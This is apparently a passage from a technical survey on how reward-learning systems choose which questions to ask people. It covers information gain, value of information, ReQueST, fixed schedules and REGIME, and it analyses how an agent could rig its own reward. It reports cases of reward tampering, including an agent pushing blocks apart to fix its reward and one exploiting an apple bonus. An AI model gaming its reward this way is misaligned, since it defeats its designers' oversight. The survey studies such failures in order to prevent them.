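The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's reward function were known, since people hesitate and make mistakes. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer is hard for the system to predict. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes maximizing the same score as searching for the question on which the candidate models disagree most.

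Suppose the person has one of two reward functions, a cautious $R_1$ or a hurried $R_2$, and the system assigns them equal probability. One query compares a robot reaching for a plate at 4.9 metres per second with it reaching at 5.1 metres per second. The other compares 1 and 9 metres per second.

| Query | Chance of choosing the slower speed under $R_1$ | Under $R_2$ | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the reward were known | Information gain |
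|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 or 9 | 95% | 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The system expects a 50–50 split on both questions, but only the answer to the second can help distinguish the two reward functions. A rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is will rate both questions equally. Volume removal, a popular earlier method, has this fault, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under this method.

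*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments and in user studies on three of them, one with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method. Information gain led to faster learning, while volume removal produced several queries whose options people could not tell apart.

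Questions also take up people's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain and prove that the selector should stop when even the best query has a negative score. *QUIVER* (2026) applies a similar trade-off to two kinds of question, a comparison and a more demanding request for a numerical adjustment, and requires the adjustment to provide at least 15% more information. These rules are compatible with separation as long as the optimizer cannot affect how burdensome each question is rated. An optimizer that could make questions look more burdensome could end the questioning early, which would violate the condition that the selector asks every query whatever the agent does.

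### Value of information

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define value of information for a system that recommends items to a user. Let $P$ be its current belief about the user's utility function $u$, and $P_a$ its belief after hearing answer $a$. The best available recommendation has expected utility

$$EU^*(P) = \max_x \mathbb{E}_{P}[u(x)]$$

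and the value of a query is the expected improvement in that figure:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_a P(a \mid Q)\, EU^*(P_a) - EU^*(P)$$

Vendrov and colleagues point out that information gain treats all information alike, although often only a little of it affects the decision. Finding out which of two terrible restaurants a user dislikes more might provide a full bit of information without changing the recommendation, so the question has zero value. Choosing queries by their value instead would avoid this problem, but finding the most valuable query is usually intractable when there are many items.

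*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses this idea for an agent that learns from comparisons. The method scores a query by the expected change in the agent's value function, which is the total reward the agent expects from its current state onwards. A selector that uses this score has the same objective as the optimizer, even if it runs as a separate program.

### Testing both scores on the child and its parents

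In the parental-advice example, a value score ranks the parents by the reward the child expects to collect after the answer, while an information score ranks them by how much the answer would reveal.

| Prior over the parents' answers | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Information from the mother | Information from the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They surely disagree | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
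| They answer independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| They always agree | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The value score picks the mother in the first row, where the learning process is riggable. Giving the choice to a separate selector that uses this score would change nothing, because the selector would pick the same parent the child would. The information score is zero for both parents, because the child already knows what each will say and would learn nothing by asking.

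The zeros come from the second formula for information gain, which starts with the uncertainty about the answer. The first formula can give a different result if the child's rule keeps both careers at 50% until a parent speaks. Each parent's answer would then remove one bit of uncertainty about the reward function, even though the child could predict that answer. The two formulas agree only if the system uses the same probabilities to predict answers and to learn from them. The parents tie under both formulas, so the information score does not favour the mother. The designer still has to break the tie with something the child cannot influence, such as the neighbour's coin.

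Another version of the grid experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much a question's value to the agent can differ from the information it provides. The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Going straight to the money is again worth 4.9 to the agent. Asking the mother first and then collecting the money is worth 9.5, so the question is worth 4.6 even though the agent already knows the answer. The best plan that starts with asking the father is worth only 0.7, so that question has a value of −4.2. The extra walking accounts for only 0.2 of that loss.

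Information gain also does not depend on the size of each career's reward, so multiplying the banker's reward by a thousand would leave the score unchanged, provided it did not alter the probabilities of the answers. But an optimizer can still influence the score by changing what the system knows. Suppose the mother will say "banker" with probability 0.8 and the father with probability 0.5, independently. The father's answer provides 1 bit and the mother's 0.72, so the selector asks the father. If the child first reads the father's diary and learns that he will say "doctor", his answer no longer provides any information, and the selector asks the mother instead. To prevent the child from controlling the choice, the designer has to compute the score only from earlier answers.

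### When a value score is harmless

Many systems choose questions by their value without rigging anything. Suppose the person's reward function is a fixed fact, and the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule using the correct probability of each answer. Its beliefs then obey conservation of expected evidence, whichever query the selector asks:

$$\sum_a P(a \mid Q)\, P_a = P$$

Any fixed plan therefore has the same expected utility whether or not the system asks the question. An answer can add value only by letting the optimizer choose different plans in different cases. So the value of a free question is at least zero and at most the value of learning the whole reward function. The −4.2 in the grid experiment is a sign that the agent is not learning about a fixed fact.

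The child's rule violates the equation when the parents are certain to disagree. Satisfying the equation isn't enough, as the chess example shows. The answers must also be evidence about something the agent cannot change.

A Bayesian version of the child would behave differently. Suppose one career in fact suits the child better, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Banking is worth 10 if it suits the child, medicine is worth 1 if it does, and the wrong career is worth nothing. Without advice, the child chooses banking, for an expected value of 5. A parent who always knows the right career raises this to 5.5, so the advice is worth 0.5. Advice from a mother who always says "banker" is worth nothing, so the child has no reason to ask her.

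A selector that uses the value score can still pass over informative questions. A parent who is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, but that advice is worth nothing to this child, which would choose banking even after hearing "doctor" because it expects 2 from banking and only 0.8 from medicine. The selector isn't rigging the reward, but it will ask mostly about distinctions that matter under the reward functions with the largest rewards. The designer has to be confident that a point under one function is worth the same as a point under another.

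*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward-maximizing agent that decides whom to ask. At each step, the agent either takes an action that yields an item of hidden utility or accepts a penalty to have one of several teachers compare two items. A random rule picks the two items. In one test, the agent recommends conferences whose papers a reader will find relevant, and its teachers are three professors, one of whom answers at random. Agents that chose when and whom to ask did better than agents with a fixed period for questions.

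Giving the optimizer this choice is safe under the assumptions Freedman and colleagues make. The teachers share one fixed utility function, and the agent updates its beliefs about that function by Bayes' rule. The agent receives each item's true utility without observing it, so no answer can make an item worth more. It seeks out the reliable professor for the same reason the designer would. However, they stress that reward learning is highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people give feedback.

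### Trusting the fool as much as the expert

Both scores need the probability of each answer under each possible reward function. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), for example, computes information gain from an explicit model of how an expert chooses among three possible answers. If that model is wrong, the scores are wrong too.

In the world with an expert and a fool, the expert's report on rocks and diamonds provides 2 bits, while the fool, who always calls both valuable, provides none. If the designer models the fool as a second expert, both sources appear to offer 2 bits, and the selector may visit the fool. If it does, the system becomes certain that rocks and diamonds are both valuable, so every further question scores zero and the selector never asks the expert. An information score therefore cannot correct this kind of error.

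How the mistake affects a value score depends on whether it is consistent. A system that models the fool as an expert in every respect expects to gain the same from either source, so it has no incentive to prefer the fool. But if it learns from experience that the fool always says +1, while its update rule still accepts whatever the fool reports, it expects to score one point for each object after visiting the fool and only half a point on average after visiting the expert. The value score is then higher for the fool, and the agent rigs its reward as the child does. An information score based on how predictable the answer is gives the fool 0 bits and the expert 2 bits.

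A subtler error is to misjudge how often teachers make mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show that a less rational teacher can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect teacher's choices reveal only which option is better, while the mistakes of a teacher who sometimes confuses similar options also reveal how close they are. Their method uses the same choice formula as Christiano and colleagues' system, but multiplies the rewards by the teacher's rationality, $\beta$, which the designer has to know in advance. If a teacher chooses one option over another 73% of the time, the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap is about 1. A designer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers a gap of 1, but if the true $\beta$ is 4, the gap is only 0.25. When the error in $\beta$ differs between teachers, the system can misjudge which reward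 differences are large and choose the wrong questions to ask next.

### ReQueST: questions about behaviour that never happened

An acquisition function can choose only from the queries it receives, and in Christiano and colleagues' system the policy supplies all of them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) removed the policy from this step in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), generates its own candidate queries and works in three stages.

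The system first learns to simulate the environment from data gathered in advance, which in the experiments came mostly from random behaviour. The resulting model $p_\phi(\tau)$ estimates how realistic a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) is.

Second, the system invents trajectories and shows them to a user, who labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It finds each trajectory by maximizing

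$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

where $J$ is an acquisition function and $\lambda$ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. Only then does the third stage begin, in which a planning agent acts in the environment and maximizes the learned reward.

Reddy and colleagues would ideally have used value of information as $J$, but computing it would require knowing how well an agent would perform after each possible answer, in an environment the system has not yet seen. They used four substitutes, each producing its own queries:

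- $J_u$ looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree most.
- $J_+$ looks for the highest predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model overrates.
- $J_-$ looks for the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of unsafe behaviour.
- $J_n$ looks for trajectories unlike any the user has already labelled.

The main safety test was a navigation task on a small map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent started at the lower left in training and at the upper right in testing. Simulated users gave the labels according to the true reward function. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that took their queries from real behaviour in the training environment. One followed a policy that maximized the current learned reward, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, and the other acted at random. They repeated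 each experiment with three random seeds.

ReQueST's reward model recognized 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines learned to recognize none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Avoiding the trap was easier than completing the task. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), published alongside the paper, reports that ReQueST's success rate varied from roughly 60% to 80%, while the baselines never succeeded. ReQueST also collected more reward than either baseline in an image-based car-racing game.

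These results show that a policy can keep important questions from coming up as a side effect of maximizing reward. The reward-maximizing baseline found the goal near its starting point and had no reason to visit the far corner, so the user never saw the trap. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this failure. They also wrote the navigation model by hand and let ReQueST ask about any position on the map, including ones the agent could not reach in a single step. When they tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

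Reddy and colleagues also tested a version that drew queries at random from the simulated environment instead of optimizing them, which separates the benefit of inventing behaviour from the benefit of the acquisition functions. ReQueST clearly outperformed this version in car racing, but in navigation and a digit-recognition task it mainly learned faster. Much of its advantage in navigation therefore came from being able to ask about the whole map.

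Reddy and colleagues also removed the acquisition functions one at a time. In navigation, performance suffered only when they removed the uncertainty queries. In car racing, removing the reward-minimizing queries did the most harm, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data. Digit recognition used only the uncertainty and novelty queries. Removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance, while the novelty queries helped early on but hurt later. Because the most useful function varied by task, a designer can't choose one in advance and expect it to suit every task.

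### Asking about the optimizer without letting it choose

ReQueST's reward-maximizing queries come from a search for high predicted reward, as does the final agent's behaviour. This need not bring back the original problem, because the selector shows the behaviour it finds to a person who can reject it, whereas the agent carries out the behaviour and collects the reward.

In the navigation task, for example, the system started with a few demonstrations in which the good states were farther up and to the right than the neutral ones. The reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward farther in that direction. The first reward-maximizing queries therefore landed in the far upper right corner, where an agent optimizing that model would have gone. This exposed the error before any agent had optimized the model. After the user labelled the corner neutral, later queries of this type moved to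 the real goal.

This selector has no incentive to obtain favourable answers because it scores each trajectory with the reward estimate it has *before* the user responds. An answer of "unsafe" does not lower that score, and the selector then starts a new search with the updated estimate. A selector trained over many rounds to achieve high values of $J_+$ would have such an incentive, even with the same formula, because questions that attract generous labels would raise its scores in later rounds.

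ReQueST's order of events is a second safeguard. The agent does not act until the questioning is over, so it cannot influence the queries or answers, or finish its task before a question arrives. Apart from the user's decision to stop, the queries depend only on earlier labels, random seeds and data collected beforehand. This largely meets the four conditions for an uninfluenceable process. However, the reward model receives no corrections once the agent is in use, and Christiano and colleagues found that such corrections mattered.

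Reward-maximizing queries also rely heavily on the user's judgement. The search selects behaviour that the model predicts people will approve of, which could include behaviour that only looks good. A user who approves such behaviour reinforces the mistake. Because the error is in the user's answers, no rule for choosing questions can eliminate it.

### A test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent moves around a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and tries to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge.

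Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Training the reward model took only another 10 hours of human work. A contractor watched simulated clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first round used 500 clips of random behaviour. The second used 200 clips that the system had optimized, half for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest. Rahtz and colleagues did not use the uncertainty or novelty queries.

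In the arena with the edge, training ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent on the true reward. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The finished agent typically ate two of the three apples. The standard agent ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before learning to avoid the edge.

A second version of the arena tested for reward tampering. The standard agent received its reward through the distance between two blocks on the floor, and it learned to push them apart, which fixed its reward at a high value. ReQueST's agent calculated its reward from a learned model of the scene, and the contractors had marked contact with the blocks as bad. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. The experiment changed both the source of the reward and the feedback about the blocks, so it doesn't show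 how much each contributed to this result.

The agent also found a way to exploit a bonus that Rahtz and colleagues had programmed for eating an apple. It received the bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, so it sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. Careful selection of questions could not have prevented this, because the agent did not learn the bonus from people.

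Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about the choice of questions. Its baselines did not include a version trained only on random clips, so the contribution of the optimized queries is unknown. Rahtz and colleagues also tuned the reward model based on the agent's performance in the real arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world application. They add that future systems may tamper in ways people cannot recognize, in which case showing the behaviour to a person would not help.

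### An interviewer trained to make its own scorer confident

ReQueST's acquisition functions are fixed formulas, but a designer can also train a selector to choose informative questions. Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026) did this in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* for a system that interviews job-seekers to find out whether they have a particular skill. People wrote all the questions in advance, and outsiders can inspect the list. One neural network selects the next question based on the conversation so far, and another, the scorer, estimates the probability $f$ that the person has the skill.

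The two networks train together. The selector's reward for a question is the scorer's confidence after a few more simulated exchanges:

$$Z = 2\,\lvert f - 0.5 \rvert$$

$Z$ equals 0 when $f$ is 1/2 and 1 when $f$ is 0 or 1. Du and colleagues describe the aim as information gain, but $Z$ is closer to a value of information. If the system must guess whether the person has the skill, the scorer's estimate of the chance that the guess is right is the larger of $f$ and $1-f$, and $Z$ is twice that chance minus one. The selector therefore receives more reward when the scorer is more confident, whether or not the scorer is right.

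In Du and colleagues' simulations, 20% of people have the skill. A scorer with only this information outputs $f = 0.2$, so $Z = 0.6$. Suppose some question provides no information, yet causes the scorer to output 0 for everyone. Its information gain is zero, but $Z$ rises to 1. The selector would learn to choose this question, and the system would confidently misjudge the 20% who have the skill.

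Training the scorer on each simulated person's correct answer works against this outcome. An output of 0 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.2, compared with 0.16 for an output of 0.2, so training pushes the scorer back towards the accurate estimate. The selector also gains nothing from steering the scorer towards "yes" rather than "no". Both networks are fixed after training, so the same conversation always gives the same probabilities for the next question.

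The prototype asked two questions after each person's self-description. A language model fine-tuned on public profiles simulated the job-seekers. Accuracy on test cases rose from 93.7% to 100% after a correction that stops the scorer's errors from varying with personality. Those figures measure the effect of the correction, so they do not show whether the trained selector selects better questions than a simpler rule would.

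Joint training is reasonable here because the correct labels are available. A system that learns a reward from human answers has no such labels, so it can't check against anything but those answers whether its reward model has become confident and wrong. A selector rewarded for that confidence could settle on questions that always produce a clear answer, such as a visit to the fool.

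## Questions fixed in advance or drawn at random

A designer who doesn't want to rely on a selector's incentives can write down every question before anyone answers the first. Scientists call the equivalent for experiments batch design. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) defines it as design in which the outcome of one experiment cannot affect the design of the others.

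### What a precommitted schedule adds

An adaptive rule works out each query from the earlier answers, while a precommitted schedule needs only the query's place in the list and a random seed:

$$\text{adaptive: } q_i = s(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, \omega) \qquad\qquad \text{precommitted: } q_i = s(i, \omega)$$

A precommitted schedule and an adaptive rule can both satisfy the four conditions for an uninfluenceable process, so the difference between them matters only if an agent corrupts an answer. A corrupted answer changes only its own entry in the record if the schedule is precommitted, but it may also change every later question if the rule is adaptive.

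Suppose a robot has 16 speed settings, and a person accepts every setting up to some limit. The slowest is always acceptable, and each question tests one of the other 15. Bisection, an adaptive rule that halves the remaining range each time, starts with setting 9. The person's limit is setting 1, but the robot gets the first answer changed from "no" to "yes". The next questions are about settings 13, 11 and 10. The person honestly answers "no" to each, so the rule gives a limit of 9. No later question tests a setting below 9, so the error goes undetected.

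A precommitted schedule would ask about all 15 settings. Changing the answer about setting 9 would leave a single "yes" among fourteen "no"s, which the designer could easily spot. Changing the answer about setting 2 is the only single change that would keep the record consistent, and it would raise the limit by just one setting.

Part of this protection comes from asking more questions than bisection does, and an adaptive rule could also recheck earlier answers. Precommitment guarantees that the checks happen whatever those answers were. It does not prevent people from being swayed by their own earlier answers, which would let one corrupted answer affect the next.

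Fixed lists also have practical advantages. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2020) mentions that they take less computation and let the questioner ask everything in parallel.

### What random draws add

An agent that can read the list of questions in advance has time to influence the answers. Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the child has time to persuade one of them to say "banker". If the child knows that the mother will answer, it persuades her and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. If a neighbour tosses a coin to choose the parent after the persuading is over, the child gets 10 only half the time, for an average of 5.5. If the neighbour instead draws one name from ten relatives, all of whom would otherwise say "doctor", persuading one of them raises the average to only 1.9.

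Randomization therefore reduces the benefit of tampering with any one answer, but an agent can still rig the process. An agent that can persuade all ten relatives does as well as before. Random selection also adds nothing to the candidate pool, so if clips are drawn at random from the policy's own behaviour, the policy still determines what people might see.

The draw has to come from a person or device that the agent cannot influence. A child who tosses the coin and secretly tosses again once if it loses will get the parent it wants three times out of four. The draw must also come after the agent's last chance to influence the answers, or stay hidden until then. A computer's random number generator meets this requirement only if the agent cannot predict its next output.

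### An agent that randomizes its own reward

What is chosen at random matters just as much. The neighbour's coin toss determines only whom to ask, and the parent's answer still determines the career. If the child instead tosses its own coin and becomes a banker on heads and a doctor on tails, without asking anyone, the toss determines the career.

If the parents always agree and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the child's expected reward function is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ whether it asks them or tosses the coin. The choice between asking and tossing therefore satisfies the unriggable condition, although a child that tosses the coin learns nothing about its parents' advice and half the time ends up in the career they would have rejected.

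The process is influenceable. In a world where both parents would say "banker" and the coin would land tails, the child becomes a banker if it asks and a doctor if it tosses the coin. The child's action determines its reward function, so no fact about the environment can determine it.

The child may well prefer the coin. Both options are worth 5.5 on average, but if waiting for a parent to answer lowers the value by 1, asking is worth only 4.5. An agent that settles its reward immediately can also start working towards it sooner. To stay unriggable, the agent has to weight the coin to match its current expectations. If it has learned that its parents will probably say "banker", a fair coin shifts the average towards medicine.

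### The cost of ignoring the answers

Fixed lists usually need more questions. The table compares several ways to find the robot's speed limit, assuming every limit is equally likely and every answer is honest.

| Method | Questions for 16 settings | Questions for 1,024 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 4 | 10 |
| Fixed list of single settings, long enough to be certain | 15 | 1,023 |
| Single settings in random order, stopping once the answers settle the limit | 10.3 on average | 682 on average |
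| Fixed list of questions about binary digits | 4 | 10 |

A fixed list of single settings has to be so long because identifying most limits takes two particular answers. For example, a limit of 6 is established only when the person has accepted setting 6 and rejected setting 7. In a random order of 15 questions, the later of two particular questions comes, on average, at position $\tfrac23 \times 16 \approx 10.7$. The slowest and fastest limits each need only one answer, which comes at position 8 on average. The average over all 16 limits is 10.3 questions.

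Stopping early brings back some of the danger of an adaptive rule. If settings 9 and 10 come first, and the robot changes the answer about setting 9 to "yes", the questioning ends immediately with the wrong limit. A fully precommitted schedule also fixes the number of questions.

The *adaptivity gap* is the worst-case ratio between the performance of the best adaptive rule and that of the best non-adaptive one. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) uses this same threshold problem to show how large the gap can be. Suppose we have asked a quarter of the $n$ possible questions, following a fixed list. Each of the two questions that settle a randomly chosen limit has at most a one-in-four chance of having been asked, so the chance that we have asked either is at most one half. We therefore have to continue at least half the time, which means the list requires at least $n/8$ questions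 on average. Bisection needs only about $\log_2 n$, so the gap grows at least in proportion to $n/\log n$.

The last row of the table shows that the gap depends on which questions the designer may ask. If the settings are numbered from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, the designer can identify the limit by asking for each of its digits, and none of these four questions depends on the others. *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization* (Variani, Lahouel and colleagues, 2015) describes the same contrast for a point on a line of length 1. Four fixed questions about intervals can guarantee an error of no more than 1/10, while both bisection and four fixed questions about digits can guarantee 1/32.

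However, a question about the last digit amounts to asking whether the fastest speed setting someone accepts is odd-numbered. That is a strange question for a person, and a comparison of two robot movements cannot express it. The digits list also has no redundancy, so corrupting the first digit moves the limit by eight settings, just as in bisection, even though the other questions stay the same.

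When some answers are wrong, adaptive questions again have an advantage over fixed ones. Variani and colleagues studied fixed schedules that repeat questions about the more important digits more often. In one ten-question example, the best schedule asked for the first digit six times, the second three times and the third once. With $n$ questions, the logarithm of the average squared error falls in proportion to $\sqrt n$ under their schedules and in proportion to $n$ under adaptive bisection.

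Other problems have gaps of different sizes:

- **Choosing the best of many options.** *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming* (2008) constructs a case in which adaptive testing of $n$ options does better by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. One trial is enough to rule out most options, and the adaptive tester can spend the remaining trials on the few that are left. Multiplying the fixed plan's budget by $\gamma$ reduces the gap only to about $\sqrt{n/\gamma}$.
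- **Searching for rare items in batches.** In the worst case in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018), the advantage of testing one item at a time grows at least in proportion to the batch size.
- **Deciding between hypotheses.** *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) separates the benefit of choosing when to stop from the benefit of choosing what to ask. Both grow with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong conclusion. The second benefit is zero if one question is so good that the answer to any other is just a noisier version of the answer to it.

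The best adaptive rule is never worse than the best fixed list, since it could always ignore the answers. But in practice designers usually use greedy rules, which look only one question ahead, and *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) shows that these are generally suboptimal too.

A greedy rule can even do worse than a fixed list. Suppose the goal is to find out whether the child's parents agree, and there is time for two questions. Each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, and an aunt's guess about whether they agree is correct 60% of the time. Asking one parent provides no information about whether they agree, so a rule that maximizes immediate information gain selects the aunt first. That leaves time for only one parent, so the rule ends with about 0.03 bits. A fixed list of both parents provides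 the full bit.

### When precommitment costs nothing

In one important model, the answers have no bearing on what to ask next. Suppose each query has a list of numerical features $z_i$, such as the speed of a movement and its distance from a plate. The person gives a numerical rating $y_i = \theta^\top z_i + \text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is the unknown weight the person gives each feature. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with variance 1. The designer's initial uncertainty about $\theta$ is also Gaussian, with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. After $m$ ratings, the uncertainty about $\theta$ has covariance matrix $V^{-1}$, where

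$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \text{information gained} = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\det V}{\det \lambda I}$$

The ratings $y_i$ appear in neither formula. They change the best estimate of $\theta$ but not its uncertainty. With a single feature equal to 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the variance falls from 1 to 1/2 after one rating and to 1/3 after two, whether the person loves or hates the movement. The designer can therefore calculate how much information any list of questions will provide before asking anyone, and no adaptive rule can obtain more than the best fixed list of the same length.

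Golovin and Krause use this property to place temperature sensors. The best location for the next sensor depends on whether the earlier ones work, but not on their readings. If failures are independent, the best fixed placement still achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best adaptive placement.

Statisticians call a list that maximizes $\det V$ a *D-optimal design*. Suppose three earlier queries varied only the speed, each by one unit, and $\lambda = 1$. Then $V$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and its determinant is 4. Another query about speed would raise the determinant to 5, while one about distance would raise it to 8. The criterion therefore favours queries about features that earlier queries have neglected.

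The result applies only to information about $\theta$. If the goal is to find the best movement, early ratings may show that some movements are no longer worth asking about, and an adaptive rule can skip them.

### Why pairwise preferences lie in between

Reward learning usually relies on comparisons rather than ratings. If $z$ is now the difference between the features of two behaviours, Christiano and colleagues' formula for the probability that a person prefers the first becomes

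$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top z}}$$

For this logistic model, the standard measure of how much a comparison adds to knowledge of $\theta$ is $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The Gaussian formula has the same $zz^\top$ but lacks the factor $p(1-p)$, which depends on the unknown rewards. This factor is 0.25 when the two behaviours have equal reward. It falls to 0.0066, about 38 times smaller, when their rewards differ by 5, because the person then almost always picks the better one. Earlier answers help a selector predict $p$, so it can avoid comparisons whose answers are already predictable. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) gives this as one reason to choose comparisons adaptively.

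When reward differences are small, every comparison has a factor near 0.25, so the model is close to the Gaussian case. When they are very large, answers are almost certain and a question's usefulness depends on what the selector already knows, much as in the problem of the robot's speed limit. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over the comparisons the designer might use. The factor then lies between $1/\kappa$ and $1/4$, so by this measure a fixed list never has to be more than $\kappa/4$ times as long as an adaptive one. If rewards never differ by more than 1, $\kappa$ is about 5.1 and the fixed list needs at most 27% more questions. If they can differ by 5, $\kappa$ is about 150 and the fixed list may need up to 38 times as many.

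Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, measured the cost for comparisons without any noise. In their model, each person has an ideal item, represented by a point in a space with $d$ attributes, and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. If the ideal point lies within distance $R$ of the centre, any fixed set of comparisons needs at least

$$\frac{2}{e} \cdot \frac{dR}{\epsilon}$$

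comparisons to guarantee an error below $\epsilon$. With 10 attributes and an error of 1% of $R$, that is 736 comparisons. Simply counting the possible sequences of answers shows that no method could manage with fewer than 77, which leaves adaptive methods a lot of room to improve. Massimino and Davenport found that they could substantially reduce the number of comparisons by using early answers to adjust where later items came from.

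A fixed list of randomly drawn items comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound, provided the designer chooses the right spread in advance. If the items are too close together, almost every comparison divides the space near its centre and reveals little about how far out the person's ideal lies. If they are too spread out, many comparisons have an obvious answer. With a fixed list, the designer cannot correct a bad initial guess along the way, as an adaptive method can.

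### REGIME: collecting all the behaviour before asking anyone

Precommitment is harder when the questions are about behaviour that an agent has to produce first. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm for this problem called REGIME. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that people compare whole trajectories according to the logistic model. The algorithm works as follows:

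1. **Explore without a reward.** An exploration procedure acts in the environment and learns to predict the results of actions. Its predictions have to be accurate for every policy the designer might later consider.
2. **Choose pairs of policies.** For any two policies, the learned model predicts the difference $z$ in their average features. REGIME repeatedly selects the pair with the largest $z^\top V^{-1} z$ and adds $zz^\top$ to $V$. This is the greedy way to increase $\det V$, since each step multiplies the determinant by $1 + z^\top V^{-1} z$. It then runs both policies in each pair once to obtain $N$ pairs of trajectories.
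3. **Ask people.** Human judges compare all $N$ pairs, in any order or in parallel.
4. **Fit the reward.** The algorithm finds the weights that make the judges' answers most likely.
5. **Optimize.** Only now does it look for the policy with the highest learned reward.

REGIME chooses its comparisons as if they were ratings in the Gaussian model, so it never needs an answer to decide what to ask next. Zhan and colleagues prove that the final policy's true expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best available, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learned model of the environment is accurate enough and

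$$N \ge \tilde O\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{1}{\delta} \left(\frac{\kappa\, d\, B R H^2}{\epsilon}\right)^{2}\right)$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of comparisons people make |
| $\epsilon$ | Allowed loss of reward; halving it requires four times as many comparisons |
| $\delta$ | Allowed probability of failure |
| $d$ | Number of features at each step |
| $H$ | Number of steps in a trajectory |
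| $R$, $B$ | Upper limits on the size of the feature vector and of the weight vector at each step |
| $\kappa$ | Largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$, which grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward of a trajectory |
| $\lambda$ | Starting value on the diagonal of $V$, which must be at least $4HR^2$ |
| $\tilde O$ | Hides constants and logarithmic factors |

Because $\lambda$ grows with $H$, doubling the length of the trajectories multiplies the bound by 32. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment. The earlier method that Zhan and colleagues use for comparison requires feedback in every round, and the number of answers it needs grows with the square of the number of states. REGIME also has to explore a large environment thoroughly, but this takes none of the judges' time.

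The exponential growth of $\kappa$ is the most serious drawback, especially for long tasks with frequent rewards. Zhan and colleagues reduce it with a variant in which people compare two actions in the same situation, judging each by how well things could go afterwards. The bound then depends on how much reward a single wrong action can lose, which is often far less than the total reward of a trajectory.

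A major advantage of REGIME as a defence against rigging is that no policy maximizes the learned reward until people have answered every question. The exploring policies seek variety, and neither favourable nor unfavourable answers help them. REGIME therefore meets the four conditions for an uninfluenceable process, as long as the exploration does not affect the judges and nothing interferes with the reward-fitting step. But the exploring policies have to try very different kinds of behaviour in the real environment, some of which may be dangerous.

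Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the feedback at the start worked badly. REGIME's guarantee suggests that collecting it early can work if the early behaviour is varied enough and the designer knows the right features. Without those features, the comparisons may not cover the final policy's behaviour well. Some real systems collect much of their feedback independently of later training. Zhan and colleagues cite as an example InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, for which people mostly compared outputs from existing models.

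REGIME is also hard to run. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no efficient method is known for finding the pair of policies with the largest $z^\top V^{-1} z$, even in small environments whose workings the designer knows completely.

### Randomized exploration with D-optimal selection

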